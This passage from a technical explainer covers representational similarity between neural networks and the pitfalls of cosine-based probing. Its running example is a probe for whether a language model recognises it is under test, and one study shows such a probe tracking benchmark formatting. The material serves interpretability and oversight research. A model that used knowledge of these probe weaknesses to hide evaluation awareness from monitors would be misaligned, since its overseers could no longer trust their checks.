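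Three of the reweighted networks predicted people's brain activity about as well as other people's brains did. This level is called the noise ceiling, and researchers often treat it as the best score a model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues question this, because two brains might compute the same hard feature in ways that don't match, and the ceiling would then leave out something important that both brains do. In their example, where the truth is known, networks that had learned several hard tasks matched each other less well than they matched a network that had learned only easy ones, so the network that couldn't do any of the hard tasks would have scored above the ceiling.

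## Comparisons between separately trained models

The planted-pixel experiments made two networks match by deliberately introducing a confound. Agreement among dozens of models that different teams trained on different data is harder to attribute to a confound. If all of them place dogs near wolves and far from lightbulbs, they have probably learned the same thing about dogs. Researchers therefore often take matching patterns of similarity across models as a sign of shared concepts.

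Shared concepts matter for safety because people state goals in terms of concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) studies machines that infer what people want from what they do. Such a machine can infer the wrong values if it misunderstands how someone sees a situation. For example, if a walker takes the long way round because they don't think of a gap in the hedge as a path, the machine might conclude that they enjoy the longer walk. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) provides some experimental support, reporting that agents with more human-like representations learned people's values faster and took fewer harmful actions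 while learning.

If models came to share human concepts simply by getting better, developers would find it easier to specify a goal such as "don't deceive users" and to check whether a model had understood it. A method for detecting deception in one model might also work in the next.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are two sets of shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the world that casts them. The paper also suggests that models should state fewer falsehoods as they converge, if their training data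 are diverse and informative enough.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, with no loss of information. Some training methods teach a model to tell things that occur together from things that don't. In the idealised world, the dot products of such a model approach

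f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

An image model and a text model would end up with the same similarities if events appeared together equally often in pictures and in text, but real data don't meet this condition. For example, Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

To measure agreement, they list each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear on both lists:

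score for one item = (neighbours on both lists) / k

With k = 10, an item with two shared neighbours scores 0.2. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average of these scores over all items. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on 1,024 items.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed with each other more. Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and more detailed captions raised the agreement. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

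### Centred kernel alignment and the width problem

The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Put each model's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per dimension, and subtract each column's average. If the tables are X and Y, then

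CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two models' full tables of dot products between inputs. Rotating a model's activations or scaling them all by one factor leaves it unchanged.

The two toy systems from the first section had an RSA score of 0.73, but their CKA is 0.90. CKA gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. In the first system, the split between benchmark questions and user requests accounts for 89% of the variance, and the second system also varies mostly along that split. CKA is therefore prone to the problem Lampinen and colleagues found, where an easy feature accounts for most of the variance and hides a hard one.

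Kornblith and colleagues kept this weighting because a measure that ignores every invertible linear change, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does, can fail to distinguish between models. These changes include stretching some directions and shrinking others. When two models have at least as many dimensions as the researcher has inputs, such a change can generally turn one model's activations into the other's, so the measure gives both models the same score against any third model.

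Take three inputs (a dog, a wolf and a lightbulb) and two models with three dimensions:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Wolf | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Lightbulb | (0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores stretching, so when there are no more inputs than dimensions, it can rate two models as identical even if one places the dog next to the wolf and the other places it next to the lightbulb. A study with 1,024 captions and a model 4,096 dimensions wide has this problem. The remedy is to use more inputs than dimensions or a measure that doesn't ignore stretching.

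Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten copies of an image network trained from different random starting points. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for one version of CCA, which is worse than guessing. In transformers, however, all the measures worked to some extent, and CKA had no clear advantage.

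### How much agreement chance produces

CKA can tell wide models apart, but width still inflates its scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For two independent sets of random activations with d dimensions and n inputs, it comes to about

d / (n + d)

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, two sets of random vectors get a similarity score of about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this figure, but wider models can still look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Deeper models are also more likely to produce a high score by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 and 24 layers require 768 comparisons.

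Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed as a threshold and compute

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. In the toy example, 8 of the 24 ways of pairing the four inputs give a CKA of 0.90, so the original 0.90 is no evidence of agreement at all.

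RSA needs this check too. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau et al., 2026) compared how a single model arranges words for states of water, such as "ice" and "steam", with how it arranges temperatures. The correlation was 0.62, but shuffling the labels still gave 0.31 on average, because the differences being compared often shared a word.

When Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, most of the CKA evidence for convergence disappeared. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart they are. Their results don't rule out convergence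 of the whole geometry, since a correlation of 0.45 is still some trend and they say only that they found little evidence of such convergence.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

Even the nearest-neighbour result depends on the size of the collection. In a small collection, there may be only one other vehicle to match with a photo of a car, so any two reasonably good models will select it. In a collection of millions, a vision model might select a car seen from the same angle, while a language model selects a caption about the same make of car.

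*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the measure could still detect similarity in the larger collection.

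A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that an agreement of 0.008 is still thousands of times what chance would give. Koepke and colleagues accept that the models share something, but argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they always compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's correction is fairly coarse.

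*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflicting retests in a similar way. According to the paper, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of one of the strongest kinds of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest kinds.

The trend towards more agreement has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, newer models did not continue the earlier trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when capability was measured in ways closer to next-word prediction. The researchers held the vision side fixed, so a better vision model might still raise the scores.

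Poor captions explain only part of the gap. Longer captions improved agreement on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its level between vision models, while RSA reached only 51–58%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Among images from a single category, which differ only in details, RSA reached 77–85% of its level between vision models.

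The choice of images also matters, as expected from the modulation effect. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and Fedorenko (2026) found that vision models agree with language models up to twice as much on images that the vision models represent alike as on images that they represent differently. The agreement may also be asymmetric. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 22 vision models with 29 language models and found that vision models align towards language more than language models align towards vision. Symmetric measures such as CKA cannot detect this difference.

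### Do models that agree also reason alike?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on problems that most solved. If models agreed because they had understood the world correctly, they should have agreed most on the problems they solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which width hardly affects, showed the same pattern as CKA. However, the result for maths was clearly the reverse, and the difference for common sense was only 0.007.

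In their comparison, models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models had a CKA of 0.612. A high raw score between two language models may therefore reflect their shared design and inputs, even if neither has learned anything.

Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as evidence that models encode problems similarly but compute answers differently. The drop could also arise because the models' later layers prepare to output words from different vocabularies. The same paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the drop.

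In their last experiment, Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to the others. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe used changed 1.5% of answers in a test on five problems and 5.5% on a larger set. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it. However, a probe that hardly beats guessing may have found little to remove, and a model doesn't need to predict its own success to solve a problem. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the models reason alike.

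### Shared geometry of words in context

The evidence for agreement is better when all the models are language models. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families, using the shuffling test from Gröger and colleagues and a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. For most of the pairs they show, CKA between layers at the same relative depth stayed above 0.7 until near the final layer. Agreement dropped when they scrambled the contexts in which words appeared. Comparisons with older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, also scored lower, so simple word co-occurrence doesn't account for everything the models share.

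They then looked at how context moves a word. Each word appeared in a neutral prompt and in others that drew attention to, say, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The difference between the two activations is the word's displacement:

displacement = activation in the new context − activation in the neutral context

Hu and colleagues tested whether models share these movements by using one model's movements to predict another's. To predict how the sensory prompt moves "lemon" in model B, for example, we would find the words that move most like "lemon" in model A, perhaps "lime" and "vinegar", and average their displacements in model B, giving the closest matches the most weight. The researchers used about 1,000 words and held out a fifth of them. Predictions from Qwen2.5-7B for three models from other families were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights.

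This is a harder test than comparing two matrices, because it has to work for words left out of the average. Properties such as how common a word is could still contribute. The models are also not fully independent. Mistral derived three of the smaller ones from a larger model in the same study, and companies train on much of the same web text. More capable models agreed more with the strongest model in the set, but Hu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of capability from that of training data quality.

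These results are compatible with the weak agreement between images and text, because models of the same kind can agree in detail while agreeing only roughly with models of another kind. Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models given the same captions, even within single ImageNet categories.

### Comparing models concept by concept

A single score such as CKA doesn't show which concepts two models share. Researchers can look for shared concepts with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Ideally, each entry corresponds to a concept. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of match between such dictionaries, translation and concept consistency. Translation means that a description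 of an activation in the first model's dictionary can be used to rebuild the second model's activation for the same input. Concept consistency means that both models' descriptions use the same entries.

In theory, if two models' activations translate into each other perfectly, their dictionary descriptions also match, and vice versa, provided that the dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly and no two descriptions produce the same activation. Large dictionaries can violate the second condition. If a dictionary contains (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then the activation (1, 1) can be described as either the first entry alone or the sum of the other two. Two models' activations could then translate into each other perfectly even though one model's description uses a single entry for "dog" and the other's combines "furry" and "barks".

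Dhimoila and colleagues trained dictionaries for three vision models and scored both properties, with 1 as roughly the best score:

| What the training rewarded, besides reconstruction | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, on the same images for both models | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, with only 1% of images matched | 0.73 | 0.80 |

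In the last row, the training also matched the overall distributions of the two models' activations and descriptions. Without any matched images, this training produced no concept consistency. This is the same ambiguity as in the unlabelled toy matrix, and a few matched images are enough to resolve it.

The alignment scores are also somewhat related to human judgments. Participants saw images that strongly activated an entry in one model, then chose which of two sets of images from another model matched them. Their odds of choosing the matching set were 2.75 times as high for entries with high alignment scores as for entries from dictionaries trained without alignment.

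This method can identify candidates for shared concepts, but it can't test the Platonic hypothesis because it assumes a version of that hypothesis. The training also rewards agreement between the models. A shared "dog" entry shows that one vocabulary can describe both models, but not that each model's activations would divide up that way on their own.

### What agreement adds to a claim about one model

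If a researcher finds a "test" direction in one model, and ten other models arrange the same prompts similarly, the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, as the arbitrary offset in the four-neuron network was. The similarity is also a reason to try a translated version of the same probe on the other models, although its accuracy there still needs testing.

Agreement among the eleven models gives much less support to the claim that the direction is specifically about testing, since all of them could be responding to the format of benchmark questions. Usama and Chang likewise warn that models may agree because they fail in the same way. Adding more models with similar training data doesn't help much, because their results aren't independent.

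Agreement is better evidence when the models are unlikely to share a confound. Image and text models are less likely to share one, but they agree mostly about broad categories. Safety often depends on finer distinctions, such as the one between a lie and an honest mistake. As Landau and Keren argue, even close agreement would not settle what the shared states represent.

Agreement also can't show that a model uses the information, since later layers may differ, as they can in Braun and colleagues' networks. Testing whether it does requires intervening in the model itself. Rane and colleagues treat shared concepts as a prerequisite for shared values, but a model could share people's concepts and still pursue different goals.

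## Cosine measurements inside trained language models

To determine whether a "test" direction responds to testing or to the format of benchmark questions, a researcher has to examine one model's activations under controlled conditions, because agreement among many models doesn't distinguish the two. The usual procedure computes a cosine or a projection in a few lines of code, but the result depends on details that papers often leave out and on features of activations unrelated to the concept.

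### From contrasting prompts to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as harmful requests and harmless ones.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer and position.
3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other to get the concept direction.
4. Take the cosine between this direction and the activation for a new prompt, or between this direction and another direction.
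5. Choose a cut-off on labelled examples, then test it on fresh ones.

*COSMIC* (2025) uses cosines between activations to choose a refusal direction. It argues that distance would penalise a strong expression of the behaviour, while cosine ignores strength. That is reasonable if only direction matters, but sometimes length matters too. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that, in the Qwen3 reasoning models, information about whether an answer was correct lay mainly in how far the activations moved. A version of its score that used cosine over time often did worse than chance. In two models without that kind of reasoning, cosine was sometimes as good as distance or better.

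The average in step 3 can hide variation between the pairs of prompts. If the activations for one pair differ by (4, 3) and those for another by (4, −3), the average direction is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.8 with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages these cosines to measure how well the direction fits the individual pairs. The result needs a baseline because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Even n perpendicular differences of equal length each have a cosine of 1/√n with their average, which is 0.25 for 16 pairs.

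The cut-off in step 5 can fail even when the ranking of prompts stays the same. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated a shift that moved every score by the same amount. AUROC didn't change, because it depends only on the ranking, but accuracy at the old cut-off fell from 73.5% to 55%.

### Choices that change the answer

Whether inputs look alike can depend on where a researcher reads the activations. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a language model that carries a running state instead of using attention, on ten sentences about unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The average cosine was 0.9999 between the final states, but 0.453 between the outputs averaged over all tokens.

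The wording of the prompts matters just as much. Noël built "test" directions for four Qwen2.5 models and asked whether larger models got higher scores. When Noël changed only the phrasing of the "deployment" prompts, the correlation between score and model size was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 for the three phrasings. Correlations over four points are usually unreliable, but each phrasing gave much the same trend on separate halves of the scoring prompts. Two published studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within the range Noël got by changing the phrasing.

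Across all 36 combinations of phrasings, the choice of model explained only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Noël also tried 12 versions of the method that fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop the start-of-text token. These details explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single factor.

### A shared offset makes unrelated vectors look alike

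Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a model's activations often all point roughly the same way. Researchers call this anisotropy. One cause is an offset that every activation shares.

Take the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and give both a third number, 20:

cos θ = (−12 + 12 + 400) / (25 + 400) = 0.94

The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but adding a third coordinate of 20 to both gives them a cosine of 0.88. Centring fixes this by subtracting the average activation from each vector. The average of (3, 4, 20), (−4, 3, 20), (−3, −4, 20) and (4, −3, 20) is (0, 0, 20), and subtracting it restores the original cosines of 0 for perpendicular pairs and −1 for opposite pairs.

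The average has to come from a broad set of inputs. The average of only the first two vectors would be (−0.5, 3.5, 20), and centring on it would leave (3.5, 0.5, 0) and (−3.5, −0.5, 0), whose cosine is −1. Centring two different vectors on their own average always makes them opposites. Similarly, centring the vectors for French sentences on their own average removes whatever they have in common, which may be what the researcher is looking for.

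*COSMIC* also defends cosine by claiming that it doesn't depend on the choice of origin. This is wrong for raw activations, as the example shows, but true for differences between averages, because the offset cancels in the subtraction. A shared offset therefore doesn't affect the cosine between two such concept directions, but it does affect the cosine between an activation and a direction. The activation (3, 4, 20) has a cosine of only 0.24 with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and centring raises it to 1.

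*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two common measures of the problem. The first is the average cosine between random pairs of activations. The second is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. For the four vectors above, these are 0.92 and 0.97, where values near 0 would mean no shared direction.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reported the best-known early measurements. In GPT-2, random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from every result. For example, if a word's occurrences in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the occurrences are less alike than random words are, despite their high cosine.

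Anisotropy persists in more recent open-weight models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models and found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of vectors at the layers of interest. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B were both at 0.99. Anisotropy in the vectors for single tokens varies widely between models. Among six large models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model.

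The effect can hide almost all of the similarity between matching labels that a researcher is looking for. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compared the vector for each audio label with the vector for each text label in models that process both sound and text. Whether the labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in the cosines for emotion, gender and language, and at most 9.7% for animals. Between 88% and 100% of the variation came from labels that were similar to all the labels in the other medium or to none of them.

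An offset matters less when only the order of similarities is used. Holmström and colleagues measured how often a token's nearest neighbours came from other languages, and centring changed this score by only 0.003 on average. Anisotropy also doesn't seem to harm the models, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic and were the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

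### A few very large dimensions

Sometimes one or two dimensions account for most of the average cosine between random words. Cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so researchers can check how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in *All Bark and No Bite*. In two of XLNet's layers, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average. In XLNet's last layer, the largest dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

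Centring removes a large number that stays the same for every input, but not one that varies. Suppose the third number in the toy vectors is 20 for some tokens and −20 for others. Its average is then 0, so centring leaves it unchanged, and the perpendicular vectors get a cosine of 0.94 or −0.94 depending on whether their third numbers match. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines computed after removing one dimension explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that such dimensions varied with a token's position in the text and whether it was punctuation.

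They recommend standardising each dimension by centring it and dividing by its standard deviation. In the toy example, this shrinks the third number from ±20 to ±1 and changes the cosine from −0.94 to −0.33. Standardising is a simpler version of the whitening behind the causal inner product. In the four models, it brought cosines closer to people's judgements of which words are similar. Another option is to compare the rank order of the dimensions instead of their values. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that the dominance of a few dimensions explained when comparing ranks beat cosine across 19 text encoders.

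Large dimensions still occur in newer models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found 4 to 38 of them in the last layer of each of eight models, whose last layers have 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after centring, the largest dimension accounts for about 9% of the variance on average and the top five together account for about 19%. This is much less extreme than in XLNet, but if the variance were spread equally across 4,096 dimensions, each would account for about 0.02%.

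Holmström and colleagues found a stronger concentration in BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, where two directions held 98% of the variance at some layers. Unlike the dimensions above, these directions can combine many coordinates. A probe using only the dominant directions did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in, while a probe using all the other directions was right 96–99% of the time. A cosine on these activations could therefore be almost unaffected by the language of the texts, even though the activations encode it.

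How researchers average tokens may contribute to such results. Macocco and colleagues distinguish the large dimensions they study from "massive activations", which are values around 1,000 times the average that occur only at particular tokens or positions. Suppose two unrelated 30-token sentences each have one token with such a value in the same dimension, and all the other numbers are random with a typical size of 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the two sentence averages will have a cosine of about 0.9.

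Deleting the large dimensions is risky. When Macocco and colleagues set the large last-layer dimensions to zero, Qwen-14B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in any model. The effect of removing the large dimensions varied by model, with almost no change in Gemma-9B and OPT-13B. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the dimensions that dominated cosine were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions.

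### Word frequency and word length

Cosine also tends to understate similarity for common words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared people's judgments with BERT's cosines on whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, while applying a cut-off tuned on other pairs to BERT's cosines classified 25% as the same. The activations for a frequent word are spread over a larger region, so two uses with the same meaning can be further apart. Adding frequency to a linear formula that predicted people's ratings from cosine hardly improved the predictions.

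Frequency still shapes activations in newer models, though differently. In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied, the large last-layer dimensions push the model towards common words. When they kept only these dimensions, OLMo2-13B predicted "the" for 21,532 of 50,000 texts. Two last-layer activations could therefore be close because both push the model towards common words. The study didn't compare cosines with human judgements, so it doesn't show whether cosine still understates the similarity of frequent words.

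Word length can also interfere. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of words with the same relation in Gemma-2-2b, such as Austria and Vienna, and Switzerland and Bern. If one direction turns a country into its capital, the vector from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the vector from Switzerland to Bern. The two were not parallel, partly because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words and the main axis of variation in the earliest layer tracked length. They lined up far better after the researchers projected out length and other distracting features. However, the method used the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so some improvement on the same words was to be expected.

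### Random directions, shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to measure the cosine that a meaningless comparison gives in the same model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) studied whether one layer of a Llama model undoes what the previous layer added to the residual stream, which would give their contributions a negative cosine. To find the chance level, the researchers compared contributions from adjacent layers at different tokens. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 that theory predicts for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the six that the theoretical value implies.

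Shuffled labels are a harder test than random directions. The researcher shuffles the "test" and "ordinary" labels among the prompts, then builds a direction in the usual way. This direction combines real activations, so it tends to lie where activations vary most, unlike most random directions. This may help explain why a direction that Noël built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered a good part of each published score.

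Probes need a further control because they can learn arbitrary rules. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed one in 2019, called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random but fixed label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising words. If the probe gets 95% on the real property and 85% on the random labels, its selectivity is the difference, 10 percentage points, and the 95% is much less impressive. Directions computed by subtracting averages aren't trained this way on the scored data, so Noël instead randomises how the direction is built.

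### Prompts that vary the confound

None of these controls removes a confound that is present in both the original prompts and the new ones. For that, the researcher has to vary the concept and the confound separately. Devbunova did this for testing and benchmark format, using four kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Purpose | Labelled "evaluation" by the standard probe | After retraining on all four kinds |
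|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Chatbot prompts | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbot prompts in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe got both kinds of mismatched prompt almost entirely wrong. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the benchmark and chatbot prompts, so length can't explain the result. Rewriting the chatbot prompts in a formal, academic tone, but without the benchmark layout, made almost no difference, which suggests that the layout was the cause.

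The retrained probe still may not detect testing in general. It labelled none of the prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. But these prompts look like ordinary harmful requests, so they may contain no sign that they come from a test.

### Whether a direction agrees with itself

A cosine between two concept directions also needs an upper reference point. Researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of prompts, so even two estimates of the same direction won't have a cosine of 1. To find the highest cosine they can expect, they split the prompts in half, build a direction from each half and measure the cosine between the two. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) calls this value a reliability ceiling.

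Varshney gives a formula for it, assuming that the noise is the same in every dimension:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts in each set before splitting, d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the two sets' averages divided by the standard deviation along one dimension. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel out of the dot product on average, but they make both vectors longer, which lowers the cosine. For refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per set and 1,536 dimensions, ρ was about 61 at the best layer. That gives κ = 627 and an expected cosine of 0.994, which matched the measured value. With 16 prompts per set, the expected cosine would be about 0.91.

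Sampling error affects how to read claims that a direction survives a change to the model. One published study found a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Varshney argues that this figure can't be interpreted without knowing how many prompts were used. In Varshney's test, the cosine was 0.9999 with 8-bit weights. This can exceed the split-half value, which is the cosine between directions computed from two halves of the data, because the directions before and after quantization came from the same prompts and shared their sampling errors. With 4-bit weights the cosine was 0.965, below the 4-bit model's split-half value of 0.980 ± 0.005, so the direction had rotated by more than sampling error would explain.

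High agreement doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) built directions for pleased versus annoyed messages. In one model's Yoruba activations, the two halves agreed at 0.943, but the direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the direction for sentence length, so it reliably measured sentence length instead of whether a message was pleased or annoyed.

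### Angry and surprised speech

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) illustrates why self-agreement matters. Kuli studied Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. For each of four emotions (angry, happy, sad and surprised), Kuli averaged the model's activations over 800 recordings from ten speakers and subtracted the average for neutral speech to get a direction. Kuli then built each direction from five of the speakers and compared it with the directions from the other five.

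At layer 24, the "angry" directions from different speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65, and "angry" and "surprise" had a similarity of 0.60. "Surprise" was therefore almost as close a match for "angry" as the same emotion from different speakers, though 0.60 alone would look like a moderate similarity between two distinct emotions. "Happy" was also barely closer to itself across speakers (0.60) than to "surprise" (0.59). "Sad" was clearly distinct, since its similarity across speakers was 0.58 higher than its similarity to any other emotion.

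A standard correction divides the cosine between two directions by the square root of the product of their self-agreements. If "surprise" has about the same self-agreement as "angry", the corrected cosine is 0.60/0.65, or 0.92. Some similarity is automatic because both directions are measured from neutral speech. If angry, surprised and neutral speech were all equally far apart, the cosine would be 0.5, well below 0.92.

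Cosines between the directions for different emotions fell by about a third when the two directions came from separate sets of speakers instead of the same ten. Kuli concludes that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions comes from shared speaker identity. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because each direction in the split comparison also comes from half as many speakers, and the extra noise alone lowers cosines.

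The activations still distinguish these emotions. At the same layer, a probe correctly distinguished angry from surprised speech 87.5% of the time for speakers who weren't in its training data. For example, if angry recordings average (5, 1) and surprised ones (5, −1) relative to neutral speech, where the first number reflects how agitated the voice is, the cosine is 24/26, or 0.92. A probe can still separate the two emotions by the second number if it doesn't vary much within each emotion. So a high cosine doesn't show that the model treats two concepts as one.

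### From a cosine to a claim

If cosine similarity to a concept's direction sorts new prompts better than similarity to random and shuffled-label directions, that is good evidence that the concept can be decoded from the activations. Researchers have to fix the cut-off, layer and wording before the test, since Noël's results show how much freedom these choices give them. Split-half agreement also shows that another sample of prompts would give a similar direction.

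To show that a direction is specific to a concept, researchers also need to test for likely confounds, as Devbunova does, and show that the direction matches its own concept better than related ones. Kuli's "sad" direction meets the second condition, but the "angry" direction barely does. Even when a direction passes both tests, the claim covers only the confounds and rival concepts the researchers included. Showing that the model uses the signal still requires an intervention.

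### Why a low cosine doesn't separate two concepts

Noise alone can produce a low cosine, which researchers typically interpret as evidence that a model represents two things separately. If two estimates of the same direction have self-agreements of 0.8 and 0.2, their expected cosine is only √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. In the study by Said and colleagues, self-agreement at the last token ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English but from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. A low cosine between the English and Yoruba directions would therefore be weak evidence that a model represents sentiment differently in the two languages. In one model, self-agreement between the two halves of the Yoruba data was only 0.10, but a probe still predicted sentiment correctly 62.5% of the time.

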